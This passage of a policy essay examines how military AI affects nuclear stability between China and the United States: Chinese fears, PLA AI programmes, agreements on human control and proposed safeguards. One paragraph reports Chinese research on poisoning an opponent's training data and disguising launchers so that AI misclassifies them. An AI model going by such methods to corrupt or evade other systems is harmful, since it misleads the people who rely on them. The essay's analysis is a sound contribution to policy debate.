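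Chinese authors worry about accidents involving China's own systems as much as America's. They fear that AI will draw wrong conclusions from thin or biased data, that hackers will feed it false information, and that officers won't be able to tell why it reached a conclusion. An opponent's AI would be even harder to predict. The Jamestown Foundation describes an April 2025 article by Zhang Gaosheng, of the China Institute of International Studies, on how AI in nuclear command systems could raise the risk of escalation. In 2026 two Chinese military institutes warned that AI could amplify false data.

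In the earlier example, independent satellites and radars confirmed each other's false alarms only about once in 26,000 years. If one AI model interpreted the data from both, and once a century made an error that caused both to appear to show an attack, confirmed false alarms would be about 260 times as frequent, and leaders would still see two sources in agreement.

Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) argue in a Chinese article on AI in American military strategy that AI will weaken nuclear deterrence because it spreads easily and is hard to trace. A threat of retaliation works poorly if the victim can't tell whom to punish. This worry is more convincing for a cyberattack on a warning network than for a large missile attack, because satellites and radars would show where the missiles came from.

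China could guard against being disarmed by dispersing its missiles early, mounting warheads on them in peacetime or using software to respond faster. Each step would make an accident more likely, a risk Li Bin warned about in 2007 in the case of keeping warheads on missiles. A government that feared only accidents would keep its forces slow to respond.

Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, say American military AI could provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike or escalate a crisis, and could also start an arms race in weapons whose capabilities are hard to observe. They want China to strengthen its own AI-enabled forces while promoting international rules and looking for common ground with Washington. Those aims partly conflict, because Chinese military AI would alarm American planners for the same reasons that American military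 AI alarms Ding and Jiang.

### What China does with AI itself

The PLA calls its programme for building AI into its operations "intelligentisation" (*zhinenghua*, 智能化). RAND describes it as one of Xi's top priorities and as part of a plan to match or surpass the American military by mid-century. In his 2022 speech to the Communist Party congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent forces. In July 2026, he chaired a meeting on military uses of AI.

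Some of this work could help China retaliate. Buckley found studies on how AI could help the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, get ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons past an opponent's defences. (Hypersonic weapons can manoeuvre while flying at more than five times the speed of sound.) If ten of 100 single-warhead missiles survived a first strike and American defences stopped half of them, five would arrive. If better evasion cut the share stopped to a quarter, an average of 7.5 would arrive. Without better evasion, China would need to start with 150 missiles to get the same result. But software can't make an ordinary warhead manoeuvre, and better evasion doesn't help missiles that are destroyed in their tunnels.

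Chinese researchers also study how to mislead AI. Yuan reports that they have discussed altering the design of mobile launchers, or contaminating an opponent's training data, so that its software misclassifies what it detects. They discuss these methods partly as a threat to command systems in general, but a country can also use them to hide its launchers, and they cost much less than new missiles.

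Other Chinese projects resemble what China fears from the United States. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes army procurement documents for undersea drones and sensor networks that could eventually track American submarines around the world. The PLA is also working on small robots that could latch onto enemy satellites and disable them. Disabling radar satellites at the right moment would help China hide its launchers, and undersea sensors near Hainan could help protect Chinese submarines from American ones. But tracking submarines worldwide goes well beyond protecting a Chinese second strike, because it would threaten the American nuclear forces that are hardest to find. China is still far from being able to do this, but the project weakens its case that only the stronger side needs to show restraint.

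China has published very little about AI in its nuclear command. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* contrasts the limited official Chinese information on nuclear command and control with the many documents the United States has released. Yuan found no detailed public discussion of China's plans.

Chinese officials and officers insist that humans stay in charge. In its arms control white paper of November 2025, the government said that people must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons must remain under human control. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts still have relatively little trust in AI and want people to be central to any nuclear decision. Their position is believable because it also suits the Communist Party. China's leader keeps launch authority to himself and stores warheads away from the officers who would fire them,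 so he is unlikely to give that authority to a program.

The same distrust could still bring AI closer to the decision to launch. The Decoder reports that China's leaders do not trust their own chain of command and fear being overwhelmed in a fast-moving conflict, which makes AI decision aids attractive to them. Software that summarises a battle for Xi would make him less dependent on his generals but more dependent on the software's data. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, told Buckley that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

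### A second asymmetry, in computing

The United States also leads China in the most advanced computer chips. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told Buckley that this adds to Beijing's worry about American military AI. Developers need large numbers of these chips to train the strongest AI models and run them on large amounts of data. With ten times China's computing power (an invented figure), the United States could search ten times as many satellite pictures in a day, or test ten times as many ways of telling a launcher from a fuel truck, but it still could not find a launcher that no sensor had picked up.

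China probably needs much less computing power to hide its nuclear forces than the United States needs to search for them, because China can test its camouflage on pictures of its own bases. It could therefore protect its second strike without matching American computing power, just as it can without matching the number of American warheads.

China can measure its nuclear inequality with the United States better than its inequality in AI. It can estimate the number of American warheads and interceptors fairly well. It can also estimate how many advanced chips American companies have, but not how many of those chips are used to search for Chinese missiles, or how well the search is going.

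China is also more ambitious in AI than in nuclear weapons. Chinese supporters of asymmetric strategic stability renounce nuclear parity, whereas the PLA treats AI as a chance for "overtaking on the curve" (*wandao chaoche*, 弯道超车), which means passing the leader while the technology is changing direction. If China succeeded, it would have more computing power but fewer warheads than the United States, and American planners would start to worry about the vulnerability of their own submarines.

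A lead in chips does not guarantee a military lead. Yuan thinks cumbersome procurement has kept the Pentagon from making full use of Silicon Valley's technology, while China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the PLA easier access to civilian technology. That would narrow the American lead, though the war in Iran suggests that the American military already uses AI on a large scale.

The gap also complicates diplomacy. The week before Buckley's article, an American commission said China's military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, which gives Washington a reason to restrict their sale. Beijing says AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Chinese officials may therefore suspect that American proposals on AI safety are partly meant to preserve the American lead.

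### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sun Chenghao, writing for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls this an important "red line" for military AI. According to Noude, no official talks followed on putting this commitment into practice.

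The Lima statement rules out letting a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself, which neither government seemed inclined to do. It does not protect China's ability to retaliate, because an American president could still use AI to find Chinese missiles and plan an attack on them, as long as the president personally gave the order.

The statement is weak even as a safeguard against accidents. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* notes that countries agree on human control but have no common definition of it. A president who had 90 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation would technically be in control. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavskikh, 2025) calls on governments to specify how much human control they require and to set limits on AI in nuclear and related systems.

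AI returned to the leaders' agenda in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. Beforehand, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares what the two governments said after the leaders met. China reported that the two sides would continue their dialogue on AI and had affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next session due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

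Lonergan regards these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that help rivals avoid misunderstanding each other. They place no limits on AI and include no verification or enforcement. They could reduce accidents by letting one government explain a malfunction before the other reacts, but they do not affect the survivability of China's missiles.

The announced results of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 did not cover AI in nuclear arsenals, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The three governments could still raise it in the dialogue on nuclear risks that they promised there. The United States and China have also been cautious about wider agreements. Yuan notes that neither joined a declaration on military AI in February 2026, and thinks China wants to keep its options open while it competes with the United States.

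### The experts' proposals of September 2026

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, Ding's co-author, published more specific proposals shortly before Xi's visit. Both have taken part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

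Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or vital infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, or an intruder could take control of it, and the country under attack might not know whether anyone had ordered the attack. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different amounts of autonomy.

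According to Yuan, the Chinese government has made a more ambitious proposal for agreements that would prohibit the use of AI-enabled weapons, including autonomous ones, against another country's strategic assets. Of the measures below, this comes closest to protecting a country's ability to launch a second strike.

| Measure | Source | Protects China's retaliation? | Reduces accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
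| Human control over nuclear use | Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Slightly, by ruling out a launch by a machine alone |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Trump and Xi, 2026 | No | Yes, if officials respond in time |
| Human decision before an AI cyberattack on nuclear command | Sisson | No, because leaders could still order one | Yes |
| No autonomous attack on nuclear command | Jiang | Only against attacks that nobody ordered | Yes |
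| Shared definition of human control | Jiang | No | Yes, by making other promises clearer |
| Military hotline for AI incidents | Jiang | No | Yes, if officials respond in time |
| No AI-enabled attack on strategic assets | Chinese government | Partly, if both sides kept the promise in war | Yes |

The Chinese proposal still has a large gap because it would restrict only attacks. The United States could keep using AI to search for missiles, then strike them with weapons that contained no AI. A president prepared to start a nuclear war would also be unlikely to keep such a promise. The ban might do more good in a conventional war, by keeping autonomous drones away from nuclear missile units. Both governments would first have to agree on which units were nuclear, which is difficult because the DF-26 can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

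China may not answer a hotline during a crisis. Chinese officials refused to take American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Two automated cyber defences could escalate against each other in minutes. A hotline for AI incidents would therefore need Chinese officers with permission to answer at once, even if they could say only that they were investigating.

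Perry World House suggests that countries may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear systems than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. This is plausible for most of the measures in the table, since neither China nor the United States would give up an advantage by accepting them. But these measures do little for the survivability of China's missiles, because improving it would require the United States to forgo something that might help it in a war.

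### Why restraint in searching is hard to verify

The most valuable promise the United States could make to China would be not to use AI to search for Chinese mobile missiles and submarines. Chinese inspectors would have great difficulty verifying it because, unlike an interceptor or a silo, which is large and takes months or years to build, a program that recognises missile trucks is just a file. Its owner could copy it, hide it, or train a new one from archived pictures after the inspectors had left.

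The United States has other reasons to do the same work. It watches North Korea's mobile missiles, and software that can find a North Korean launcher needs only some retraining to look for a Chinese one. Companies and civilian agencies also train software to recognise trucks and ships in satellite pictures. To prove that a system could not find Chinese launchers, American officials would have to let Chinese experts test it. The tests would show the experts which disguises worked and give American officials information about what Chinese launchers look like.

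Arms control has usually depended on each side being able to see the other's weapons. In the 1972 agreements, Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance or to impede them through deliberate concealment. China's deterrent, however, depends on concealment. A treaty limiting Chinese launchers would probably require China to reveal some of them for counting, and American analysts could also use the satellite images to learn how the missile force operates.

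Limits on equipment would be easier to check than limits on software. MacDonald estimated that a useful tracking system would need at least 50 radar satellites, which China could count. The two governments could agree to stay below that number, or to keep underwater drones away from each other's submarine bases. But a limit on military satellites would have little effect if the Pentagon could buy images from commercial ones, and China would have trouble detecting a small, quiet drone on the seabed. Reciprocal limits would also restrict China's own plans to track American submarines.

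China can therefore get little reassurance from an American promise about AI. It has more control over its own precautions, since it can build more launchers, move them more often and improve its decoys without American cooperation. Buckley reports that fear of American AI could make Beijing less willing to limit its arsenal.
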